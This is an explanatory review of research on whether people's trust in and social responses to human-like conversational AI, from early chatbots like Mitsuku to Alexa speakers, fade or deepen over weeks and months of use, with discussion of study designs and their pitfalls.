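# Does trust in human-like conversational AI fade or deepen over months of use?

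## What would it mean for trust in a human-like AI to fade or deepen?

Conversational AI is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language. It includes early chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps (offered mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support) and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of this software has a human manner, with small talk, jokes and expressions of sympathy, and people often respond as they would to a person. It is harder to establish whether those responses fade with familiarity or develop into lasting trust, because that takes months to observe and most experiments last minutes.

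Suppose a man starts using a general-purpose assistant in January. In the first week he greets it, thanks it and enjoys its jokes. He checks its answers about his tax return against the official guidance, tells it nothing private, and would hardly notice if the service went down for a day. By June he types bare commands and skips past the jokes, but he also uses its tax answers without checking them, has told it about his divorce, and feels low when it goes down for an evening. A researcher who measured only his politeness and enjoyment would report that the relationship had faded, while one who measured his belief in the answers, his confiding or his reaction to the outage would report that it had deepened.

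### What can change

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It is the user's perception, so a designer can encourage it but not guarantee it. Trust has at least two parts. Cognitive trust rests on judging the AI to be competent and reliable, and affective trust rests on a feeling of warmth, care or closeness. The man's confidence in the tax answers is mostly cognitive, and his willingness to talk about the divorce is probably more affective. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the AI says or handing it a task, whatever the user reports feeling about it.

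Attachment is an emotional bond that shows when someone seeks out the AI and feels distress at losing it. It need not rise and fall with enjoyment, since people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Dependence is a stronger condition, in which the person finds it hard to use the AI less, or in which their use harms them by replacing other sources of help or company.

Worries about human-like design are mostly about anthropomorphic trust, the willingness to believe, confide in or rely on an AI that comes from treating it like a person and goes beyond what its record of accuracy supports. The man has much more evidence for his trust if he stopped checking because the last forty answers were right than if he stopped because the assistant sounds like a conscientious friend. In the second case, his trust may be poorly calibrated, meaning that how far he relies on the assistant doesn't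 match how reliable it is for that task. Researchers can measure calibration by comparing how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

Questionnaires do not cleanly separate the trust people place in other people from the trust they place in technology. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) gave participants two parallel sets of trust questions, one from research on human relationships (competence, benevolence, integrity) and one from research on technology (functionality, helpfulness, reliability). Participants watched videos of a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and gave similar scores on both sets. A rising "trust" score in a long study may therefore not show which kind of trust rose.

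### Social rules without belief

People can treat a machine as a social partner without thinking that it is a person. This is the central claim of "computers are social actors", an idea that the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. On their account, social cues such as a voice or a turn in conversation trigger habits that people learned with other people and apply without deliberation. Haresamudram and colleagues list some early evidence: people preferred computers that flattered them, judged a computer more favourably when the experimenters labelled it a teammate, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. These are social responses, meaning behaviour towards a machine that follows rules for dealing with people. The best-known experiments on social responses concern politeness.

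Chatbots give more social cues than 1990s desktop computers did. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk for about four minutes with what they knew was a chatbot. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end of a scale. But when asked in an open question what had made the exchange feel human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23% mentioned the speed of response, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. A rating towards "conscious" is therefore probably weak evidence of a considered belief about machine minds.

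Some researchers have failed to reproduce the theory's classic findings with computers. Others argue that it holds mainly for new technologies, and that people's social responses start out mindless and become deliberate as they come to understand the machine. If this second group is right, people should respond to a conversational AI less mindlessly after six months of use than they did at first.

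### Two predictions

Predictions that trust will fade rest on two easily confused effects, habituation and novelty. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so the fiftieth "Great question!" has less effect than the first. The novelty effect is extra interest in something because it is new, and it passes with use. People can find the whole experience of having a chatbot novel, including the parts that aren't human-like, whereas they can habituate specifically to its human-like touches.

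Deepening here means growth over time in closeness, attachment or trust towards the same AI. Social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how human relationships form, predicts this kind of growth between people. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that people grow closer through repeated interaction in which they disclose personal information, and that they disclose more deeply as they grow closer. If this also happens with AI, users should confide more intimately and feel a stronger bond in the sixth month than in the first week.

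The theory fits chatbots in some ways. They are available at any hour, and users expect no judgement from them, which makes disclosure easier. But the theory describes an exchange between two people, and an AI has no private life to reveal, only text that resembles a confidence. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of the process. Their 492 participants went through a text-based form of the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which strangers answer increasingly personal questions. In the emotionally engaging conversations, the AI produced more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. So disclosure can quickly build closeness with a machine, but knowing that it is a machine reduces that closeness. A single session can't show whether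 this knowledge would still have that effect after six months.

Both predictions can also be true, of different systems or different kinds of trust. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* reports earlier research in which friend-like chatbots, which used informal and empathic language, quickly built affective trust in the first interactions. Servant-like chatbots were more likely to build trust in behaviour over time, by doing tasks well.

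### Fading, disappointment and learning

Besides habituation, trust can fall because the system disappoints the user. Human-likeness raises expectations, and a system that converses like an expert but fails at ordinary tasks will lose trust that it gained only from how it talks. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that expectations of virtual agents started too high for the agents' actual intelligence and that trust declined from high to low. The user may also be learning what the system can do. Someone who finds that an assistant is good at summarising letters but bad at counting should come to rely on it more for summaries and less for counting.

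These explanations differ in what else they predict. Habituation should occur even if the AI never makes a mistake, and the user's response should partly recover after a break or a change in the AI's manner. Disappointment should follow errors and appear first in cognitive trust. Learning should move reliance towards the system's real reliability in each task, raising it for some tasks and lowering it for others. A decline in politeness is harder to interpret, since a user may drop "please" because the impulse has weakened or because he has noticed that the answers are the same without it.

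Changes in trust are also harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because the AI rarely stays the same. Companies update their models and add memory of past conversations, so a user who seems to warm to an assistant over six months may be responding to these changes.

### A simple growth model

Suppose researchers give some people a warm, human-like AI and others a plain one, and ask everyone for a rating every week. A basic model of the results is:

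rating = personal starting level + b × time + c × human-likeness + d × (time × human-likeness)

The personal starting level accounts for some people rating everything higher than others do. The coefficient b is the weekly change among users of the plain AI, and c is the advantage that human-likeness gives at the start. The weekly change in that advantage is d, so d is the most relevant coefficient for whether the effect of human-likeness fades or grows.

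In this invented example, enjoyment ratings run from 0 to 100, human-likeness is 0 for the plain AI and 1 for the warm one, and the average starting level is 60. Let b be −0.4 points per week and c be 8 points. The table gives the average ratings at the start and in week 25 for three values of d.

| Invented value of d | Plain AI | Warm AI | Advantage of the warm AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 60 → 50 | 68 → 53 | 8 → 3 |
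| 0 | 60 → 50 | 68 → 58 | 8 → 8 |
| +0.2 | 60 → 50 | 68 → 63 | 8 → 13 |

Enjoyment of the warm AI falls in all three rows, but the effect of human-likeness fades only in the first. In the second, people have tired of chatbots in general. In the third, human-likeness matters more in week 25 than it did at the start, even though the warm AI's rating has dropped by five points. A study that followed only users of a warm AI would show a decline in all three cases and could not distinguish between them.

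A negative d could reflect habituation, but it could also reflect disappointment if the warm AI raised hopes that the plain one did not. To tell these apart, researchers need to fit the model separately to enjoyment, belief, confiding and distress, and to look at when errors occurred. The model also assumes a constant rate of change, whereas a novelty effect would probably drop steeply and then level off, so researchers need to add terms that allow for a curve.

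Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They fitted models to ratings from a four-week trial, with a term for time multiplied by human-likeness and a separate starting level and slope for each participant. They measured human-likeness by how relationship-seeking an AI was, meaning how strongly it showed personality, emotion and personal interest in order to build a bond with the user.

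### What single encounters show

An experiment with one conversation can estimate c and nothing else in the model that involves time. Many such experiments have been run, and their estimates for trust are modest. In *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined 108 samples totalling 11,053 people who had dealt with physical robots, chatbots and other service AI. The more human-like people found the machine, the more they liked it (a correlation of 0.53) and the more they intended to use it (0.35). The correlation with trust was 0.19, so perceived human-likeness accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust. A meta-analysis of 78 studies of robots, summarised by Haresamudram and colleagues, did find a medium-sized positive effect on trust, though.

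Such correlations may partly reflect the reverse effect, since a person who already trusts a machine may describe it in more human terms. Experiments that vary the design avoid this problem, but their results are less consistent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found several with no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of speakers and robots, and found that the agent's body and voice each affected how human it seemed but not how much people trusted it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, in which the most human-like version of a chatbot scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the least human-like one. They measured trust with survey questions and a game played for money. Trust did not rise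 in every country, and design choices that raised it in one country could lower it in another.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the weak link between human-likeness and trust. The study varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately and had participants rate it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. The same step in competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no detectable effect on perceived human-likeness. The participants were mostly students and the least competent version was deliberately poor, so the exact ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the results suggest that initial trust in a chatbot is mainly cognitive, based on its competence, and that warmth contributes less. Long studies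 can then track warmth's contribution over time.

Single-encounter studies also provide weak evidence about familiarity. In the meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, people with prior experience of robots anthropomorphised them very slightly more (a correlation of 0.07), and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users of AI. Neither result looks like habituation. But people who find machines personable may be more likely to keep using them, and comparing experienced users with newcomers can't rule that out.

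### Ways to study change over time

To see whether a person's trust has changed, researchers have to measure it more than once. A panel study questions the same people several times, so it can show whose trust rose and whose fell, but it cannot by itself show that the AI caused the change. A repeated cross-section asks different people the same questions each time. It tracks a population well, but the average can shift without any individual changing, for example when cautious latecomers join the early enthusiasts. Diaries record details that people forget by the time of an interview, such as the day they stopped saying thank you to the AI, but they usually come from few participants, who know that a researcher will read the entries. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a warm or a plain AI, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI's design.

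*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares these trials with field studies, which it takes to include both diaries and analysis of real chat logs. Trials isolate causes, but they typically last only weeks, and people who know their conversations are being logged may behave differently. Field studies capture ordinary use but leave causes uncertain, and companies hold most of the data. The paper also discusses simulated users, which are cheap and put nobody at risk but drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods.

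Every design that follows individuals suffers from attrition, the loss of participants during the study. When Hwang and colleagues asked companion-app users to talk to a new chatbot once a week, 110 people completed the first week, 95 the second, 91 the third and 84 the fourth. Such losses matter most when the people who leave are the ones who have lost interest. If five users rate an AI at 80 and five rate it at 40, the average is 60. If three of the low raters then quit, the average rises to about 69 although nobody's rating has changed. The personal starting level in the growth model corrects for this error because it compares each person with their own earlier ratings. It can't recover the decline of someone who grew bored in the third week and never filled in another form. Surveys of current companion-app users have a larger gap of the same kind, since they miss everyone who tired of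 the app and deleted it before the survey began.

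## Did people tire of earlier computers and chatbots?

Earlier computers and chatbots were far less capable than today's assistants. The desktop computers studied in the early 1990s displayed fixed text, and most social chatbots of the 2010s picked their replies from scripts and could not refer to earlier conversations. But researchers followed people who used some of these systems for weeks or months, and the results are early evidence on whether people's social responses to machines last.

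### Politeness to a desktop computer

People tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested whether people are also this polite to a computer (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999, *Are people polite to computers?*). A computer showed each student 20 facts about American life and then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, and it praised its own teaching. The student then rated the session on 21 qualities, such as "competent" and "friendly". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in a different room, and a third on paper. To avoid suggesting a person, the experimenters gave the computer no face or voice and had it call itself "this computer" rather than "I".

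Students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who had changed computers. Their ratings also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign of white lies. Each group had only ten students, but all of them used computers daily. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) concluded from this and similar experiments that treating media like real life "applies to everyone" and that "thinking will not make it go away". Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. If that is right, experience with computers should not change this response.

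In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, mostly in their early twenties. She used the original scripts but dropped the paper group. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the original difference in how much the ratings varied also disappeared. The original gap between average ratings was about one and a half standard deviations. Given Heyselaar's sample size, a gap of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely.

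Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new. The original students used computers mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that discussed its own performance would have been new to them. She notes that other researchers found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to robots in 2021. She warns that people could stop responding socially to chatbots and virtual therapists within a generation.

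It is hard to decide what counts as new. Heyselaar did not measure novelty separately, so researchers can easily call a technology new when the effect appears and old when it doesn't. Others have drawn different conclusions from her result. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to language models because the models are still emerging, whereas *One size fits all?* suggests that robots may no longer be an emergent technology.

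The replication may also have failed for other reasons. Heyselaar notes that people now expect computers to share data, so her participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the first would receive what they typed into the second. Both of her groups averaged close to the original "polite" score of 5.6, which fits this explanation, although ratings from different countries and decades aren't strictly comparable. The original result may have been inflated by chance, as large effects in groups of ten often are. Finally, Heyselaar compared students from two generations rather than the same people at two times, so her participants may never have formed a habit of being polite to desktop computers, rather than having lost one.

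### Three weeks with Mitsuku

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, asked 118 people, mostly students, to chat with a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, for at least five minutes each time. Mitsuku had the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds. It was among the best chatbots of its day and had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize, an annual award for the most human-like program. After each conversation, participants completed a questionnaire on social attraction (how much Mitsuku appealed to them as company), self-disclosure, intimacy, empathy, interaction quality and how competently Mitsuku communicated. The researchers also measured feelings of friendship.

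Croes and Antheunis interpreted the answers using a model that divides relationships into five stages: acquaintance, build-up, continuation, deterioration and ending. Two people meet and form a first impression. If they like each other, they disclose more and grow closer, and the relationship may then stay stable for a long time. It deteriorates when the attraction, disclosure and other processes that sustained it weaken, and one of them may end it. These processes should therefore still be growing stronger three weeks into a promising new friendship.

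With Mitsuku they weakened from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship were low. The researchers also found a novelty effect, in which the chatbot became predictable after the first conversation and people enjoyed talking to it less. In the model's terms, the relationship went from acquaintance to deterioration with little build-up in between.

This is good evidence that people tired of Mitsuku, but the study had no comparison group. People who had to chat with a human stranger every three days and complete a questionnaire each time might have lost interest too. The study also didn't include a plainer chatbot, so it is unclear whether people responded less to Mitsuku's human-like manner or were just bored in general.

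### A social machine or a repetitive one?

In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), Croes and Antheunis said that participants were delighted at first that they could hold a conversation with a robot. Then they noticed that Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible replies. They liked it when Mitsuku did refer to an earlier conversation. These comments suggest that people tired of Mitsuku's poor conversation, and not necessarily of a machine behaving socially.

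The transcripts allow a partial check. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022) analysed 420 of the conversations, seven from each of 60 participants. Trained coders split the text into short utterances and marked those containing self-disclosure, questions, humour, empathy or expressions of similarity such as "I love animals too". They also marked Mitsuku's inappropriate replies.

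Mitsuku's self-disclosure fell from 28% of its utterances in the first conversation to 20% in the seventh, and its expressions of similarity fell from about 3% to 2%. It did not become less funny or less empathic, and its rate of inappropriate replies didn't change significantly. If bad replies explain the growing disappointment, people must have become less patient with them.

The coders found no significant decline in how much participants disclosed, how many questions they asked or how often they joked. About a quarter of participants' utterances revealed something personal, and their disclosures were more intimate than Mitsuku's. The more questions Mitsuku asked, the more they disclosed, and this relationship was as strong in the last conversation as in the first. So they kept answering personal questions even as they liked the chatbot less, perhaps out of habit or because answering was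 the easiest way to get through five minutes of an experiment.

The transcripts can't show what people had tired of. The coders did not count repetition, which was one of the participants' main complaints, and Croes and colleagues did not test whether anything in a conversation predicted how people rated it. Researchers need to vary repetition deliberately to find out whether it causes the decline.

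### An exercise adviser with small talk

The computer scientists Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had already run a longer trial with a more useful program. They built Laura, an animated exercise adviser that spoke aloud on people's home computers for about ten minutes a day. Users replied by choosing phrases from menus, which prevented the misunderstandings that Mitsuku's users had encountered. The program could also store details that users gave, such as that they liked to exercise with a friend, and mention them later.

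The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to three groups for 30 days. One group talked to a version of Laura that made small talk, joked, sympathised, asked about the time since they last spoke and moved in a friendlier way. Another talked to a version that gave the same exercise advice but did almost none of this. The third group recorded their exercise and had no adviser. The researchers measured the bond between user and adviser by adapting a questionnaire that psychologists use for therapists and their clients.

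| Measure | Plain Laura | Friendly Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond on day 7 (out of 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond on day 27 (out of 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking on day 30 (out of 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue on day 30 (out of 4) | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye on day 30 | 35% | 69% |

The bond did not fade between the first week and the fourth, and the friendly version kept its advantage. That advantage may have grown slightly, from 0.21 to 0.31 points, but the researchers tested each date separately, not the change between them. They also used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a difference to count as significant. The clearest difference was in the goodbyes, where people could choose between "Bye" and telling Laura they would miss her. Two weeks after the sessions ended, people who had used the friendly version were still keener to work with her again.

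The friendliness didn't make people exercise more, though. Most participants found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, even though the researchers had written different scripts for each day. One said that every response seemed new at first, but "towards the end I could tell what she was going to say". The repetition annoyed people, and a few said it made them less motivated to exercise. The menus had removed most misunderstandings, so repetition alone seems able to tire people. But the annoyance evidently coexisted with the bond, so a person can tire of what a machine says and still feel attached to it.

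### Changing the script

Bickmore's group then ran an experiment on repetition with 24 people aged 55 to 75, who talked to an animated walking coach at home for a dollar a day. One version used the same wording and order of topics every time. The other chose at random among five conversation structures, several wordings for each remark and five background pictures. People used one version for about 100 days on average, and the 18 who remained then switched to the other for 126 days.

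People were more likely to talk to the coach on a given day if it varied, and more likely to report a strong wish to continue. This supports the idea that predictability drives people away. But they talked to the coach less often as the months passed. With the unvaried coach, the wish to continue became slightly more common over time, which simple boredom would not explain. People also walked about 850 more steps a day with the unvaried coach. The researchers suggest that identical feedback may help form a habit, or that people took the more entertaining coach less seriously.

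In another experiment, the coach told 26 people daily stories, presented either as her own life or as a human friend's. People who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more and used the system more often. They did not rate the coach as more dishonest, even though a computer character could not have lived that life. Enjoyment still fell in both groups, by about 0.035 points a day on a five-point scale, or roughly one point over four weeks. The researchers blamed the decline on the small stock of story fragments.

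One study from the same group found a social response that grew stronger. In *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011) followed 25 people, nearly all of them women over 55, who wore pedometers and talked daily with an animated exercise counsellor for six weeks. At the end of each session, either the counsellor or a line of plain text asked how long they had walked the day before. People like to report good behaviour and avoid reporting bad behaviour, so the study tested whether participants were more likely to start a session after a day of more walking. They were, and over the six weeks this effect grew large in the group that reported to the counsellor but became small in the group that reported to plain text.

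This doesn't fit well with the idea that social responses simply wear off, but the sample was tiny and the measure was indirect. People may skip a session after a lazy day because they are ill or busy rather than embarrassed in front of a cartoon character.

A virtual coach can also remain useful for much longer than six weeks. Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body* (2020) describes a year-long study of Carmen, a coach that Bickmore and his collaborators built for older Latino adults. Carmen spoke English and Spanish and asked about people's favourite television shows and sports teams. People walked significantly more over the year, and she was as effective as a trained human adviser. Walking more doesn't show that they felt close to her, but the coaching worked even if the novelty wore off.

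### Systems that remember and vary their replies

If people tired of Mitsuku largely because they could predict it, they should tire more slowly of a system that remembers them and writes new replies. The experiment with the varied coach supports this directly, though it changed the wording, order of topics and background together, so it can't show which change mattered. The evidence on memory is thinner. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, people who used a stress-management chatbot for four weeks grew frustrated because they kept logging their moods and saw little sign that the chatbot used the information. They rarely faulted its exercises, and they wanted signs that it was listening more than extra empathy. Later interviews with users of Replika, a companion app with more advanced conversation than Mitsuku, found that closeness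 grew gradually over 12 weeks.

But an assistant can word each reply differently and still praise every question. None of these experiments tested the effect of a predictable manner separately from that of predictable content. Most participants talked to the machine because researchers had asked or paid them to, so the studies are a poor guide to how many people would have continued by choice or how attached those people would have become.

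The early studies provide even less evidence about reliance. Participants rated Mitsuku as a companion and had no task to entrust to it, and Laura gave standard advice about walking. In both cases, people had little chance to discover over weeks of use which answers they should have doubted.

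## What happens to voice assistants after months in the home?

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, that people activate by voice. American adults owned 118 million of them in 2019, according to *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020). Smart speakers spread because people wanted them, and owners could stop using them whenever they liked, whereas participants in the Mitsuku and Laura studies talked to those programs because researchers had asked them to.

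Alexa has a woman's name and a human-sounding voice, and many owners hear it every day for years. Voice assistant companies also keep logs of commands, so researchers can compare what people did with what they remember doing. But the original Alexa was poor at conversation. According to *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), it generally treated each remark as a separate request and often lost track of the conversation. Its conversational skill is therefore unlikely to explain any closeness people developed with it over several months. The household studies can't isolate the effect of the human voice because they had no version without it, unlike a later ChatGPT trial that compared text with voice.

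### From a friend to a thing

Cho, Lee and Lee (2019), in *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, followed eight households for 12 weeks as they used their first Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa. They used diaries, surveys and interviews to describe how the device lost its presence in the home. Its voice interface, physical form and fixed location all affected what people expected of it. These features may also explain why people forgot about it, since a small, silent object on a shelf is easy to overlook. They chose the topic because earlier research had found that some households used their speakers less over time, but had not explained why. Their study is therefore better evidence of how use declines than of how often it does.

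*Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021), in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, reported on internal Amazon planning documents from 2018 to 2021. According to the documents, in some years between 15% and 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by the second week. Amazon said the documents were outdated or inaccurate, according to Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*. Even if the figures are right, people who stop within two weeks have had little time to become familiar with the assistant. Some may have received the speaker as a Christmas present and never found a use for it.

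People who kept using Alexa used it for few things. Tech Monitor, describing the same documents, reports that most owners used voice functions only to play music, set a timer and turn on lights. Within three hours, most users had discovered half the features they would ever use. Bentley and colleagues found something similar in 2018 when they analysed about 65,000 commands to Google Home speakers in 88 homes, over an average of 110 days. People made some kinds of command longer as they tried new ways of talking to the speaker, but they rarely explored new topics.

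People can keep using a voice assistant for a long time even if they use it for only a few things. Senette followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used the older version of Alexa at home for nine months, mostly for music. She generally had 600 to 850 interactions with it a month, with no sign of decline. The speaker was off throughout August 2025, and in September she used it more than in any other month. Habituated responses recover after a break, but her use had not been falling before August. She may have been making up for a month without music.

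### Changes in both directions

The woman in Senette's study became more sociable with Alexa after she got used to it. She began saying good morning and goodnight to it and asking how it was, mostly when nobody else was in the room. She called it "my Alexa" and worried that other family members would change its behaviour by talking to it. Social exchanges made up 10% to 16% of her interactions each month, with no statistically significant trend.

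As she grew more confident, she also became frustrated. She started asking follow-up questions, such as why a programme was missing from the television listings Alexa had just read out, and Alexa often failed to connect them to the previous answer. She hadn't had this problem as a beginner because she had only given it single commands. So people can become disappointed as they get used to an assistant, because they start to attempt conversations it can't manage. This is one person's experience, and Alexa may have mattered more to her than to most users because she had already given up on a tablet she found too hard to use.

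In "Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information", Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) found that people's views of a voice assistant changed in opposite directions within three weeks. They gave Echo speakers to seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant, interviewed them every week and telephoned them daily for a diary entry. One participant described Alexa as "company" in the first week and compared it to a program in the last. Another first saw it as a person or companion and later as "a good object to have". But a woman who had felt odd talking to a machine came to call it "an invisible friend", and another who had felt silly was exchanging greetings with it by the third week.

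Heyselaar's proposal that people respond socially only to new technology doesn't explain why these two women warmed to Alexa. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to treat the device as a person when they want company. One of the women missed having someone to say goodnight to after a long marriage. The two participants who cooled toward Alexa complained that its chat feature did not really respond to them. Nearly everyone in the study lived alone, so living alone does not explain the difference.

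Participants' views could also change within minutes. One said that Alexa was just an object when it sat silently, but that she could think of it as a person when it answered her. A researcher who asked her once a month might record a large change in anthropomorphism just because Alexa had been silent one time and answering her the next. Pronouns are not reliable evidence of anthropomorphism either. One woman called Alexa "her" because saying its name would have activated it.

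### A friendship score that rose

Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues ran a larger and longer study in Germany, *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior* (2023). They gave speakers to students who didn't own one and collected long-term data from 85 of them. The students kept the devices for nine months, but the analysis covers the first four, before the researchers began asking them to try particular functions. The students completed a questionnaire, adapted for voice assistants, that psychologists use to study close friendships. It asks about topics such as attachment, sharing and loyalty.

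The researchers divided the students into a "friend" group, which gave higher scores, and a "non-friend" group. Between late November and mid-February, the friend group's average score rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. The non-friend group's average hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.53.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers grouped the students by their February scores. If nobody's feelings changed but their answers varied a little between questionnaires, students who happened to answer high in February would be more likely to land in the friend group. Their November scores would be lower on average, so the group would appear to have warmed to the assistant. The average for both groups together avoids this problem. It rose only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.2, and remained well below the middle of the scale.

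When asked directly, the students rated the assistant an average of 1.2 out of 7 as a friend and 6.1 as an information source. Wienrich and colleagues conclude from the friendship questionnaire that people see assistants as friends far more than they admit or realise. The scores only weakly support this, because even the friend group mostly disagreed with the statements about friendship. It is safer to conclude that some students felt slightly closer to the assistant over 11 weeks, but very few thought of it as a friend.

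The two groups differed more clearly in their command logs. Among the students with complete logs, the friend group gave 5.6 commands a day and the non-friend group 3.7, a difference that was not statistically significant because individuals varied so much. But the friend group said hello or goodbye about nine times per person over the whole period, compared with once for every two people in the non-friend group. The friend group's commands also stayed about 3.9 words long from the first month to the last, while the non-friend group's shrank from 3.3 words to 2.9. The non-friend group may have become less polite, or they may have learned how few words the speaker needed.

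### Why a survey of owners cannot show growth

A much larger survey, of 500 owners in the UK, seems at first to show trust and closeness growing together (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021, *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*). It measured trust with questions about matters such as reliability, closeness with statements such as "I'd like to get to know Alexa better", and anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "friendly" and "curious" described the assistant.

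Among the 328 Alexa owners, trust correlated with closeness at 0.58 and with anthropomorphism at 0.31, while closeness and anthropomorphism correlated at 0.40. The researchers called closeness "relationship development" because the statements they used to measure it came from a theory of how human relationships progress in stages. But they asked each person only once, so they measured how close people were at that time, not whether they had become closer.

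These correlations could have arisen in several ways. People may have grown close to Alexa and come to trust it as a result, or they may have found it reliable first and liked it for that. They may also have trusted Amazon before they bought the speaker and so viewed everything about it favorably. Consistent with the last explanation, trust in Amazon correlated with both trust in Alexa (0.48) and closeness to it (0.50).

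Seymour and Van Kleek found almost no correlation between how long people had owned a smart speaker and how much they trusted it (−0.006), though they had expected longer-term owners to trust it more. Closeness (0.06) and anthropomorphism (−0.02) were also unrelated to length of ownership. The researchers suggest that Alexa's social manner may satisfy people from the first day, leaving less room for trust to grow.

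However, a correlation of zero doesn't show that individuals' trust stayed the same. Imagine that half of new owners rate their trust at 70 out of 100 and the other half at 50, for an average of 60. Over a year, everyone's trust falls by ten points, and the less trusting half, now at 40, give their speakers away. The remaining owners are all at 60, so a survey would find the same average among new owners and people who have owned a speaker for a year. To detect the fall, a panel study would have to keep questioning people who gave up their speakers.

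### Abandonment, routine use and unnoticed trust

Suppose three people are each delighted with a new smart speaker, but six months later none of them has anything to say about it in a diary. Anna abandoned hers and unplugged it in March. Ben routinely uses his to time pasta and play the radio, with no more social feeling than he has for his kettle. Clara has come to trust hers without noticing. She has relied on its reminders about her tablets for so long that she no longer keeps track of them herself, and she accepts its answers to health questions without checking.

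A researcher who recorded only enthusiasm would conclude that the relationship had faded in all three cases. Logs would distinguish Anna from the other two but might not distinguish Ben from Clara, because both could give the same number of short, impersonal commands. Ben still trusts the assistant to run a timer, probably with good reason, since he would soon notice if it failed. Clara's trust carries more risk because she may not find out when an answer about her health is wrong.

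The table shows what several measurements should reveal in each case.

| Measurement | Abandonment | Routine use without social feeling | Unnoticed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands by each person | Fall to almost none | Continue, often for a few simple tasks | Continue, and may extend to more important tasks |
| Response to a wrong answer | No answers to follow | Checks it if the matter is important | Acts on it |
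| A week without the speaker | Makes no difference | Uses another device | Misses the speaker, or forgets tasks it handled |
| An equally accurate speaker with a plain manner | Makes no difference | Use stays the same | Reliance falls if it came from the human-like manner |

The last measurement is the most useful for identifying anthropomorphic trust. If Clara relies just as much on an equally accurate plain speaker, she is probably responding to its track record or acting from habit. If she starts checking its answers, the human-like manner was probably contributing to her trust. Researchers would have to limit the wrong answers to harmless topics, such as the year a film came out, and tell participants about them afterwards.

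Studies also need to measure each person's use. Garg and Sengupta, who interviewed 18 families and analysed their Google Home logs, point out that earlier long-term studies measured use only for whole households. If a father loses interest in the same month that his daughter discovers the speaker's jokes, the household's total may not change.

Even a person's own use of a device is an imperfect guide to how they feel about it. *The robot that stayed* reports interviews with families four years after they received a social robot. Some used it every day and others just kept it in the house, but emotional attachment was a common theme. The interviews show that someone can stop using a machine and still care about it. However, a robot has a body and may be easier to become attached to than a speaker, so we can't infer how common such attachment is among Alexa owners.

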